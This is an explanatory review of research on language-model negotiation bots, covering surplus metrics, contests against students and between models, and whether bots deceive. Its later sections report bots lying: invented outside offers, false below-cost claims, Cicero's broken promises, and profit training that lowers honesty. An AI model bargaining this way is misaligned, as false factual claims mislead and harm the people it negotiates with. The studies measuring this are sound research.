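A seller with several possible buyers also has to consider whether another buyer would pay more. If one buyer offers $55 for the desk and another would pay $75, accepting the first offer earns a surplus of $5 and gives up a possible $25. *Learning to Sell* (2026) tested this kind of market, with one seller, several products and a limited number of messages to share among the buyers. General-purpose models tended to settle early and make many sales at the expense of total surplus. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the seller's surplus, matched or beat all of them, including some with more than a trillion parameters. It also did well with types of buyers and price ranges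 that were not in its training.

### Asking people which negotiation was better

Surplus may leave out things clients care about, such as getting the product they wanted rather than a cheaper substitute. Oh and colleagues therefore based a score on people's judgments. They built AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets in which a buyer's bot haggles over goods such as cameras and drones. In all but the simplest market, the parties may mislead each other, and some markets add a monopoly, payment by instalments, a seller with a bad reputation or a choice of several products.

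The researchers showed 180 people pairs of conversations between bots and asked which was better. They then fitted the weights of a score, called MERIT, to predict the answers:

$$\text{MERIT} = 1.01\,\frac{L-p}{L-c} + 0.88\,\frac{a-p}{a-c} + 1.10\,m$$

Here *p* is the price paid, *L* the buyer's limit, *c* the seller's cost and *a* the seller's first asking price. The last term, *m*, measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted, with 1 for an exact match. If the seller of the desk first asks $90 and the buyer pays $62, the first fraction is 18/30, the second is 28/40, and the score is about 2.3 out of 3.

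MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone, with an accuracy measure of 0.80 against 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. But it too favours making a deal over walking away. A buyer who pays their full limit of $80 gains no surplus but still scores about 1.3, while one who walks away scores 0. People may well prefer to get the desk, but if they value having it enough to justify the higher score, their real limit was above $80.

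Oh and colleagues first used the score in prompts. A bot's private reasoning tended to be vague without the score, such as a plan to feign disinterest, but a bot given the score estimated the seller's cost and calculated what each price would be worth. The average score of the six recent models rose from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several. Even with its built-in reasoning in use, GPT-5.1 improved from 2.00 to 2.13 with one product.

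These bots had an advantage because they had been given the formula used to grade them, so the researchers also had another model compare pairs of conversations without the formula. It usually chose the bots with the MERIT prompt, typically in 70% to 83% of comparisons with ordinary reasoning.

For training, the researchers took gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and had it imitate the buyer in the conversations that people preferred. The seller in the test was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not appeared in the training conversations:

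| Method | Score, one product | Deal rate, one product | Score, several products | Deal rate, several products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 1.33 | 89.3% | 0.99 | 65.3% |
| MERIT in the prompt | 1.41 | 91.3% | 1.41 | 86.6% |
| Training on preferred conversations | 1.33 | 89.6% | 1.46 | 93.1% |

In negotiations over one product, training achieved almost nothing, and prompting, which takes fewer resources, worked better. With several products, training did best, perhaps because all the conversations that people had judged involved several products. Most of that gain came from closing more deals, since the average score per deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. Oh and colleagues credit human negotiation strategies for the improvement, but language models wrote all the conversations and people only chose between them.

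## How well do current bots bargain with people and with each other?

In a test with business students at Yale, OpenAI's GPT-5 got better deals than the students when they haggled over a single price. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students did about as well as the bot. Other studies found that bots did worse, but they mostly used weaker models and had them bargain with copies of themselves.

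### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues ran these tests for PieArena at the end of negotiation courses. Students typed messages to the bot on a website and had up to six rounds to reach a deal. In the final lecture, 89 of them tried to sell a small property to GPT-5. The bot could pay up to $200,000 more than the lowest price the student could accept. Of the 89 negotiations, 82 (92.1%) ended in a deal.

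Some students bargained with plain GPT-5, and others with GPT-5 using a scaffold. Before each message, the scaffold had the model update its notes on what the student seemed to want, marking each point as stated or guessed. The model then wrote a private plan with a goal for the round, some tactics and an offer to make.

For the main comparison, the researchers picked 68 of the 82 deals at random, so that both versions of the bot appeared equally often and each side spoke first in half of the deals. They did the same with 40 deals from the job negotiation:

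| Negotiation | Bot | Student's average surplus | Bot's average surplus | Bot's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale | Plain | $83,721 | $116,279 | 58.1% |
| Property sale | Scaffolded | $75,176 | $124,824 | 62.4% |
| Job offer | Scaffolded | 28,388 points | 22,682 points | 46.2% |

In the sale, GPT-5 took more than the students did, with or without the scaffold. The difference between GPT-5 with the scaffold and GPT-5 without it was small enough to be due to chance.

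Part of GPT-5's lead may have come from its role. The students were always the sellers, and no pairs of students played the same sale for comparison. When models haggled with each other over a contractor's price, Zhu and colleagues estimated a role effect of 0.47 on the scale of their skill scores, which would give one side about 62% of the surplus even between equally skilled bots. The students also had a reason to settle, because completing a deal at any price gave them a chance to win $200 in a prize draw.

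The job negotiation was a take-home assignment, and every student faced the scaffolded bot. Of 55 negotiations, 51 (92.7%) ended in a deal. Students were randomly assigned to play recruiter or candidate. They got 53.8% of the surplus on average, but the margin of error (44.5% to 62.9%) includes an even split. The test would probably have detected a medium-sized advantage for either side, but not a small one.

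Just before the assignment, the students had a lesson on trading one issue for another, the skill they needed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even with this coaching, the students did not reliably beat the bot. But the experiment can't show whether the coaching helped, because every student received it. The students' share was 54%, compared with 40% in the sale, but the game, the roles and the setting had changed too. Teaching half the students before the assignment and the rest afterwards would have shown whether the lesson helped.

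A post on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, said that the bots "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation". That claim fits only the property sale. Also, only about half of the students who named their programme were doing an MBA.

### Finding a good deal

A bot can get a large share of a deal that is bad overall. Zhu and colleagues tested how well people and bots find good deals by having 23 pairs of students negotiate another job offer and having 13 models each negotiate it with a copy of itself.

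On average, the students' deals reached 87.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. Plain GPT-5 reached 96.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%), did clearly worse than the students.

With the scaffold, no model did clearly worse than the students. However, these averages cover only valid deals, and the scaffold made valid deals rarer for some models. Counting a failed negotiation as zero changes the picture:

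| Model | Version | Valid deals out of 20 | Joint surplus per deal | Joint surplus over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Plain | 19 | 80.0% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Scaffolded | 20 | 90.3% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | Plain | 19 | 85.4% | 81% |
| Grok 3 | Scaffolded | 15 | 96.2% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 20 | 75.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scaffolded | 12 | 86.0% | 52% |

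With the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 made better deals and created more value overall. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made better deals with it but created less value overall. Some of their failures may have been reporting errors, since a deal counted only if both copies of the model reported identical terms.

### A trading game without words

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, roughly matched people in a trading game, though it never played against them. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people online for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* and put them in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while every other colour had a private value between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as two green chips for three blue ones, and the others could only accept or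 refuse. They could not exchange messages. The researchers paid each player their gains from one of their two games.

The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of a Bayesian program written for this game. The program keeps a probability for every combination of values the other players might have and revises these probabilities as it gets more information. Suppose it offers three green chips, worth $1.50, for three blue ones, and a player who has enough blue chips refuses. The program then rules out any value below 50 cents for a blue chip to that player. For each possible swap, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that somebody will accept, and it proposes the swap with the highest result.

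In the version with three colours, the people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain, and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across the versions with two, three and four colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%, and the Bayesian program captured 74% to 80%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for. Many of GPT-4o's proposals would have gained it little or even cost it money, and the other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted them. Since the score is the group's total, such trades don't lower it as long as the chips go to someone who values them more. But a client whose bot traded like this with strangers could lose a lot of money.

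The Bayesian program proposed swaps in which it would get more than it gave. Other players often refused, yet it still did best. It might do less well against people, because it assumes that a player will accept any profitable swap. If a person refused one because it seemed unfair, the program would wrongly estimate how much they valued the chips.

### The price of a house

*LLM Rationalis?* is more critical of language models. It uses the house sale from Heddaya and colleagues' experiment, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suits both sides. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times. People's median price was $230,000, the midpoint of that range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at about $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

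All four models' buyers anchored their offers at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The paper treats this as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain. But the buyer's instructions may partly explain it, since the ones the paper prints, from a later stage of the experiment, give $225,000 as the buyer's target price.

The paper also compares how people and models gave way, by fitting a curve to each side's offers:

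$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

Here *x* is the turn and *y* the offer. Unlike the concession rule used in the simulated freight market, this curve can stay nearly flat, change quickly and then flatten again. A rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns, measures how brief the quick change is. If a buyer makes most of her concessions within two of six turns, the index is about 0.67.

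People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. The models scored about the same as people when selling (0.56 to 0.74) but only 0.01 to 0.39 when buying, which means that as buyers they spread their concessions over much more of the negotiation. When offers keep rising, the seller has little reason to stop asking for more.

Another test put one or both sides in a strong or weak bargaining position. The strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. The weak buyer had young children, lived in an apartment and had found no other house. When the bots also had details of the house and the neighbourhood, the strong buyer paid more with o4-mini, a median of $235,000 against $233,800 for the weak buyer. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 regardless of which side was strong or weak. Only GPT-4.1-mini charged the weak buyer noticeably more than the strong one, $233,800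 against $230,000.

A buyer with several other houses to choose from seems to have little reason to pay the full $235,000, so this is probably a real weakness. It is less clear how far the price should have moved, because the instructions changed the story but not either side's limits. The paper contrasts the models with people who adapt smoothly to their situation, but its human data come only from the ordinary version of the sale.

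The paper also claims that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but its evidence is weak. All four models were small and came from one company. Each bargained only with itself, and every deal divided the same $10,000, so whatever a model lost as the buyer it gained as the seller. Such an experiment can reveal a model's habits but can't rank the models by skill.

### Why the studies disagree

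The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the results:

| Study | Bots | Who the bots faced | People for comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Students | Students trained in negotiation | Share of surplus |
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Copies of themselves | Paid online participants | Group's total gain |
| *LLM Rationalis?* | Four small OpenAI models | Copies of themselves | Participants in an earlier experiment | Price and pattern of offers |

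The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. One of the four models in *LLM Rationalis?*, o4-mini, also took part in PieArena, where it reached worse deals than pairs of students did in a job negotiation where GPT-5 reached better ones. GPT-4.1, a larger relative of two of the other models in *LLM Rationalis?*, also did worse than the students. The studies therefore largely agree about the weaker models.

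Scaffolds seem to matter less. GPT-5 beat the students on price without one. When Qian and colleagues had the models draft several proposals and then choose the best, the results changed little.

The participants also differed between the studies. Students at the end of a negotiation course should be harder to beat than strangers recruited online, which makes GPT-5's results more impressive. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. But nobody in these experiments had much money at stake. Qian and colleagues' participants earned about $12 on average, including a fixed $4, and the students bargained mainly for course credit and feedback. People might prepare more carefully, or walk away more readily, when selling their own house.

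The studies also measured different things. *LLM Rationalis?* treats a price in the middle of the range as the human standard. Such a price shows that a deal was even, but it is weak evidence of either side's skill.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A bot often fails to get a better deal even when it knows what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, negotiate the purchase of a car. The two bots had to settle ten issues, including price, delivery time, model, interior and warranty, and each had its own private values. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

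There were 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 is as bad as walking away, and 1 is the best deal a side could hope for:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer got better deals. The seller's score fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

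In their private reasoning, the bots that had a list of the other side's priorities mentioned those priorities early and mostly got them right. This shows little more than that they had read the list, but bots without one also guessed the priorities better than chance.

To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues looked at each change a bot made to its offer. They picked out the changes that moved towards what the bot believed the other side wanted. For these, they calculated

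$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

where the *K* issues are the ones the bot itself cares about most, *θ*ₖ is how much it values issue *k*, and *Δ*ₖ is the change in its offer on that issue. If *g* is positive, the bot got something for its concession.

Suppose the desk's seller cares most about the price and learns that the buyer badly wants delivery today. If she offers same-day delivery and raises her price from $62 to $70, she has made a trade, and *g* is positive. If she keeps the price at $62, she has given the delivery away, and *g* is zero. For the bots' concessions, *g* was usually near zero or negative.

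Sellers conceded more than buyers did. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the issue. Sellers who gave in on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how strongly either side cared about price. The bots seem to have started from that number and made small adjustments. However, the researchers did not set the opening prices, so something else could have influenced both prices. Assigning opening prices at random would be a firmer test.

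Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both bots to name something to give and something to ask for in return before every offer. This did not bring deals closer to Pareto optimal, and among bots that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. Each proposal could be a sensible trade by itself but not fit with the other side's next one.

The scaffold in PieArena worked better, at least in the deals that bots completed. Its notes on the other side's wishes clearly improved the deals of only 3 of the 12 models tested with it. Adding the plan, which the model revised every round, raised this to 6. This supports the view that bots need more than knowledge of the other side, and suggests that a plan for the whole negotiation helps more than a form filled in before each offer.

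Newer models may already be better at using what they know. Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiment with only one other model, DeepSeek-R1, also from 2025. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 made full use of such knowledge in TERMS-Bench, though that test did not require trading one issue for another.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations between models

On December 5, 2026, Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The report does not name the models or researchers, but its figures match those of a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, published in April.

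Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 goods. For 400 of these, there was a price both sides could accept. The seller always named the first price, and the two had up to ten rounds. These are the average shares of the surplus in those 400, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
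| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Every model did better as a seller than as a buyer, perhaps because sellers named the first price. The choice of model mattered about as much as the role. o3 got 61.8% of the surplus when it bought from DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 11.6% when it bought from o3. In the desk sale, which had $30 of surplus, those shares are worth about $18.50 and $3.50.

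The stronger models were also more consistent. As a buyer, o3 got between 44% and 50% of the surplus whether the goods were cheap or expensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where a poor offer was less likely to give away the whole surplus.

The best seller here was o3, which opened at three times its minimum price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. *LLM Rationalis?* treats extreme opening offers as a weakness, but o3's quick concessions afterwards seem to have kept buyers from leaving. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model.

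Bergemann and colleagues see this as a way of finding out how much each buyer will pay. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing o3's opening price. o3 may simply be better at judging when to give way, in which case a weaker model that copied its opening price might only lose deals. Hard bargaining can also work better against bots than against people. Facebook's hardest-bargaining bot did well against another bot in 2017, but many people walked away from it.

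### Do stronger models bargain better?

Zhu and colleagues had their 13 models bargain with each other over a job, a licence for an invention and a contractor's price. GPT-5 came first overall, with or without the scaffold, but no model was best at everything. Without the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the job and licence negotiations combined and eleventh on price. The models' skill scores imply that, if neither model had an advantage from its role or from speaking first, GPT-5 would take about 69% of the surplus against Claude Opus 4.5 on price, and Claude would take about 55% in the job negotiation.

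Newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and always calculated the value of its deals correctly, but it ranked third overall without the scaffold and ninth with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash got this calculation right only 12% of the time, yet it came fourth without the scaffold. Many models in the middle of the ranking were too close to separate with confidence.

When models differ more in ability, the stronger ones do seem to bargain better. The best models in these contests found better deals than pairs of students, and GPT-4o-mini came far behind newer models in TERMS-Bench. Many models could not negotiate reliably. Of the 232 that Zhu and colleagues could run, 83 failed a test that required a model to walk away in all six negotiations because the two sides' demands were incompatible. Only 20 of the remaining 149 completed six valid job deals in a row.

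All the models in PieArena, the Yale tournament and the car negotiations date from 2025 or earlier, so many of these results may not hold for newer ones. Findings about the simplest errors are the most likely to be out of date. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own deal only 5% of the time, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never got it wrong. Qian and colleagues tried o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in their chip game, but neither could reliably propose a valid swap. *LLM Rationalis?* found that small models did not adjust to whether their position was strong or weak, which is weak evidence of how the best current models behave.

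Today's best bots may also do better than GPT-5 did in the job negotiation, where it roughly tied with students, but GPT-5.2's ranking is a reason not to assume that every new model improves. In a price negotiation, better models on both sides can help the clients avoid missing a deal, but they can't give both a larger share, and the client with the weaker bot may still end up worse off than before.

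## Do bargaining bots deceive the other side?

Bargaining bots often mislead the other side, though how often depends on what counts as deception. If the seller of the desk would take $50 but never says so, she is withholding information, which leaves the buyer no worse informed than before. If she says she can't go below $70, she is bluffing about her reservation value, which the buyer can't check. A buyer who doesn't care when the desk arrives can feign interest by insisting on delivery today, then giving it up for a lower price. He can do this without saying anything false, because he is only making a demand. But if the seller invents a rival offer of $75, or says a pine desk is oak, she is making a false statement of fact.

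### The books the bot didn't need

Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which Facebook's 2017 bot showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave the item up as a "compromise". In their published example, the bot and a person had four books, two hats and a ball to divide. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2 points apiece.

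The bot offered the person only the ball, which would have given them 2 points. The person refused. The bot then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 and the person 6. The books were worth nothing to the bot, but the person could not see that.

If the bot gets *h* hats and the person gets all the books and the ball, the bot scores 5*h* and the person scores 10 − 2*h*:

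| Hats for the bot | Bot's points | Person's points | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 30 ways to divide the pile, only these three are Pareto optimal. The other 27 all give the bot a book or the ball, which lowers the person's score without raising the bot's. The deal they made also has the largest total score and the largest Nash product, so two players who had shown each other their values and wanted the best deal by either measure would have chosen it too. The scores are therefore no evidence that either player misled the other.

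The person may still have missed out on points. If they had known that the bot cared only about the hats, they might have held out for a hat and scored 8.

The bot may not have been feigning anything. It would score 10 with or without the books, so its reward gave it no reason to leave them out of its demand. It may have asked for "everything else" because people often did. The only false statement in the conversation was the person's remark about the ball, quoted earlier. Lewis and colleagues don't count cases like this or compare them with openings that left out the worthless items, so it is unclear whether the tactic raised the bot's score.

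### Does "deceive" fit a machine?

Lewis and colleagues wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive" simply by trying to achieve their goals. They also noted that deceit is a complex skill, which children learn fairly late, because it requires guessing what someone else believes. This is a reason to doubt that "deceive" fits these bots, since the network predicted words and had no separate record of the person's beliefs, and rollouts favoured whichever message led to high-scoring simulated endings. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured dishonesty in much more capable models and still described words such as "lying" as metaphorical.

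Others judge deception by its effect. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* that some philosophers say a deceiver must intend to create a false belief, while others say that causing one, or letting one persist, can be enough. On the second view, Facebook's bot deceived the person if its demand led them to believe that it wanted the books.

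Abdulhai and colleagues turned the second view into a measure called belief misalignment:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here *φ* lists the facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's estimated probabilities for those facts are *b*₀ at the start and *b*ₙ after the bot's *n* messages. Suppose the listener at first thinks there is a 50% chance that the bot values the books, and a 90% chance after its first demand. The bot doesn't value them, so the true value is 0, the error has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, and the score is 0.4. A misleading demand raises the score even though it contains no false statement.

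This measure agreed with people's ratings of 60 conversations better than the alternatives did. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages and 0.61 for a count of false ones. The choice of measure also affects which tasks look worst. The game with books, hats and balls had the highest rate of deceptive messages of the four tasks, about 40%, but the lowest belief misalignment. (The models were from 2024 or earlier, and other language models estimated what the listener believed.)

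With newer models, researchers can also look for intent in the private explanations that accompany messages. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4. The buyer, GPT-5.1, valued it at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost. In its private explanation, the seller wrote that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6 but that it should push for more. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected that too, again claiming it was below cost, and both sides got nothing.

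The false cost claim looks like a deliberate lie, but the model's explanation is weaker evidence of that than it seems. The required format put the explanation after the message, so the model may have been justifying something it had already written. In other negotiations in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would lose it money, and 11 of those times its explanation recommended rejecting the price. Erdogan and colleagues do not treat the false claim as proof of intent.

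A model may also make a false statement because it lacks the correct information. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first tests each model on the relevant facts in a neutral setting, then scores it for deception only in cases where it passed that test. This rules out ignorance but doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

### Cicero's promises

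Meta tried to design its bot Cicero, presented in 2022, to be honest. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. The seven players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. They don't have to keep their promises, and alliances tend to break down because only one player can win outright.

Cicero's planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. A language model then wrote a message meant to fit those moves. Meta's researchers wrote in *Science* that basing messages on the moves Cicero intended made it more honest and better at coordinating. However, Cicero kept planning during the conversation, so its final orders could differ from the plan behind an earlier message.

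In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents did not know that it was a bot.

*AI Deception* (2023) uses records of Cicero's games to dispute Meta's claim that the bot would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after the two agreed not to attack each other. Playing as France, it arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England help with its defense. It once explained an absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

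The attack on Russia fits either account. Cicero may have planned to keep the peace when it made the agreement and found a better move later. In that case the promise was honest when made, though that didn't help Russia. The promise to England is harder to defend, because Cicero had already arranged the attack on England. The claim about a girlfriend shows a gap in the design, because tying messages to planned moves could only help with statements about moves.

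*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) distinguishes false promises from changes of mind by comparing the moves a player discusses with the orders that player had in mind before talking and the orders they finally gave. If a promised move appears in the early orders but not the final ones, the player probably changed plans. If it appears in neither, the promise was probably false from the start. The study found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled with both deception and persuasion, so its victories seem to have come mainly from good tactics.

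### How often language models mislead

Language models will play a deceptive role if asked to. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena and told some bots to act desperate. One GPT-4 buyer wrote in its private reasoning that it had to "show desperation to try and get a better deal". It then told the seller that it was in a terrible bind with very limited funds, and asked to pay 45. In the usual version of this game, the buyer has 100 to spend and values the item at 60. Pretending to be desperate raised bots' payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. The researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to what bots do without such instructions.

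Later studies measured deception by bots with ordinary negotiating instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some models invented outside offers, o4-mini most of all. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to count lies. These are some of the results for models without a scaffold:

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, all negotiations | Lies per 100 messages, price only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 |
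| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 |

Most of these models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price-only negotiations leave little to argue with except claims nobody can check, such as costs, urgency and other offers. But Gemini 3 Pro lied less in these negotiations than in those with more issues, so the explanation can't be complete.

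The rates depend heavily on the rules for counting. GPT-5 counted a false claim about a bot's own limit as a lie, along with invented facts such as a boss's refusal to approve a price, so a bot that bluffed as many human negotiators do would get a high rate. But false claims about preferences didn't count, so a bot could feign interest in worthless books and score zero. Even with the same rules, eight language models agreed only modestly. Two people counted lies in 96 of the conversations, and their counts correlated at 0.64. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with the average of theirs.

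Miceli-Barone and colleagues rated bots' honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lying, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information, and 3 and 4 mean increasing openness. Five models each bargained against copies of themselves over cheap groceries. When one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own, the better-informed bots averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they typically misled without quite lying. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average of the five models, and in one conversation it claimed its minimum price was about $1 higher than it was.

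The boundary between 0 and 1 is uncertain. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave more scores of 0, although it ranked the experiments in nearly the same order. The only human check covered 20 negotiations and was done by one of the researchers.

Misleading the other side did not seem to help these bots. The side that knew less got 58% to 70% of the surplus. It usually opened with a demand beyond the other side's limit, which it did not know, while the better-informed side made softer offers and conceded more. In PieArena, by contrast, bots that lied more than their opponents tended to do slightly better. Neither study randomly assigned bots to lie or tell the truth, so neither shows how much lying affects the outcome.

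Miceli-Barone and colleagues found better evidence that rewarding profit makes bots less honest. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to increase its own surplus. Honesty wasn't part of the reward, but the bot's honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. The trained buyer's better prices depended on its messages, since its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers blocked them. One trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on the typical deal. These results are much like what Lewis and colleagues reported in 2017, but with measurements before and after training.

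Inducements such as pressure or a conflict of interest can make models more deceptive without further training. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on professional tasks other than bargaining and found that inducements increased deception even in models that rarely deceived without them.

### Is bluffing wrong?

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* Carr compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing because everyone expects it. In his view, a negotiator who misstates what he will accept is doing the same thing, and the standards of private life don't apply.

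Many of the magazine's readers objected. The comparison is weak partly because poker players choose to play and know the rules, whereas a customer or a job applicant may not realise there is a game. The philosopher Thomas Carson took a middle position in 1993. He argued that it is usually acceptable for negotiators to misstate their positions if they have good reason to think the other side is doing so, but usually not otherwise.

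The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers focus on what a statement is about. They forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but a comment on the rules says that people don't ordinarily take a party's claims about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. The desk seller's "I can't go below $70" would probably pass this test, but her invented offer of $75 would not.

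Carr's defence works best for bots when both sides are experienced companies whose staff expect hard bargaining. It is much weaker when a shop's bot haggles with someone used to posted prices. Facebook's bot would also have trouble meeting Carson's condition, because Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their training conversations as generally honest. A legal duty to reveal that a negotiator is a bot would help only a little, since customers would still not know which of its claims to believe.

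Most bots also seem to expect honesty, or at least act as if they do. In the grocery negotiations, the less-informed bots scored between 2.3 and 2.7 on a 0-to-4 trust scale, where 2 means they weighed claims critically. This makes it hard to defend bluffing against them on the grounds that both sides understand nobody is telling the truth.

### What candour costs

A client might accept some deception if an honest bot got worse results. To measure the difference, Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to persuade buyers to visit a house without misleading them about it. Belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, a reduction of 77.6%. The score for persuading buyers was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this was no significant sacrifice, but it is a drop of about a quarter. However, the scores varied widely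 between conversations. Some of the buyers who weren't persuaded may have avoided visiting a house that didn't suit them.

In the grocery negotiations, both buyers and sellers did better when the other side knew their limit than when neither side knew the other's. Their share of the surplus was 5 to 21 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the role. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse, since a side that knows the other's limit can demand everything up to it. The advantage arose because the bots failed to exploit what they knew, and it may not last, since a better negotiator presumably would exploit it. The researchers also supplied the limits, so the bots had no reason to doubt them, as they might doubt a figure the other side announced.

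Erdogan and colleagues studied what happens when everyone's values are known. They gave ten models either the exact values or something vaguer, such as which goods the other side preferred. The table shows how much of the largest possible total gain the bots achieved:

| Setting | Model | Vaguer information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
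| Trade in two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade in two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade in ten goods | GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |

The damage was worst in the auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and could not change it. If the desk's buyer and seller had to do this, the seller might ask for $75 because she knows he will pay $80, while he might offer $55 because he knows she will take $50. The desk would go unsold, and they would lose the whole $30 of surplus. With less information, each might have named a more cautious price, making a sale more likely. When different models met in the same auction, knowing exact values lowered the total gain in all six combinations tested.

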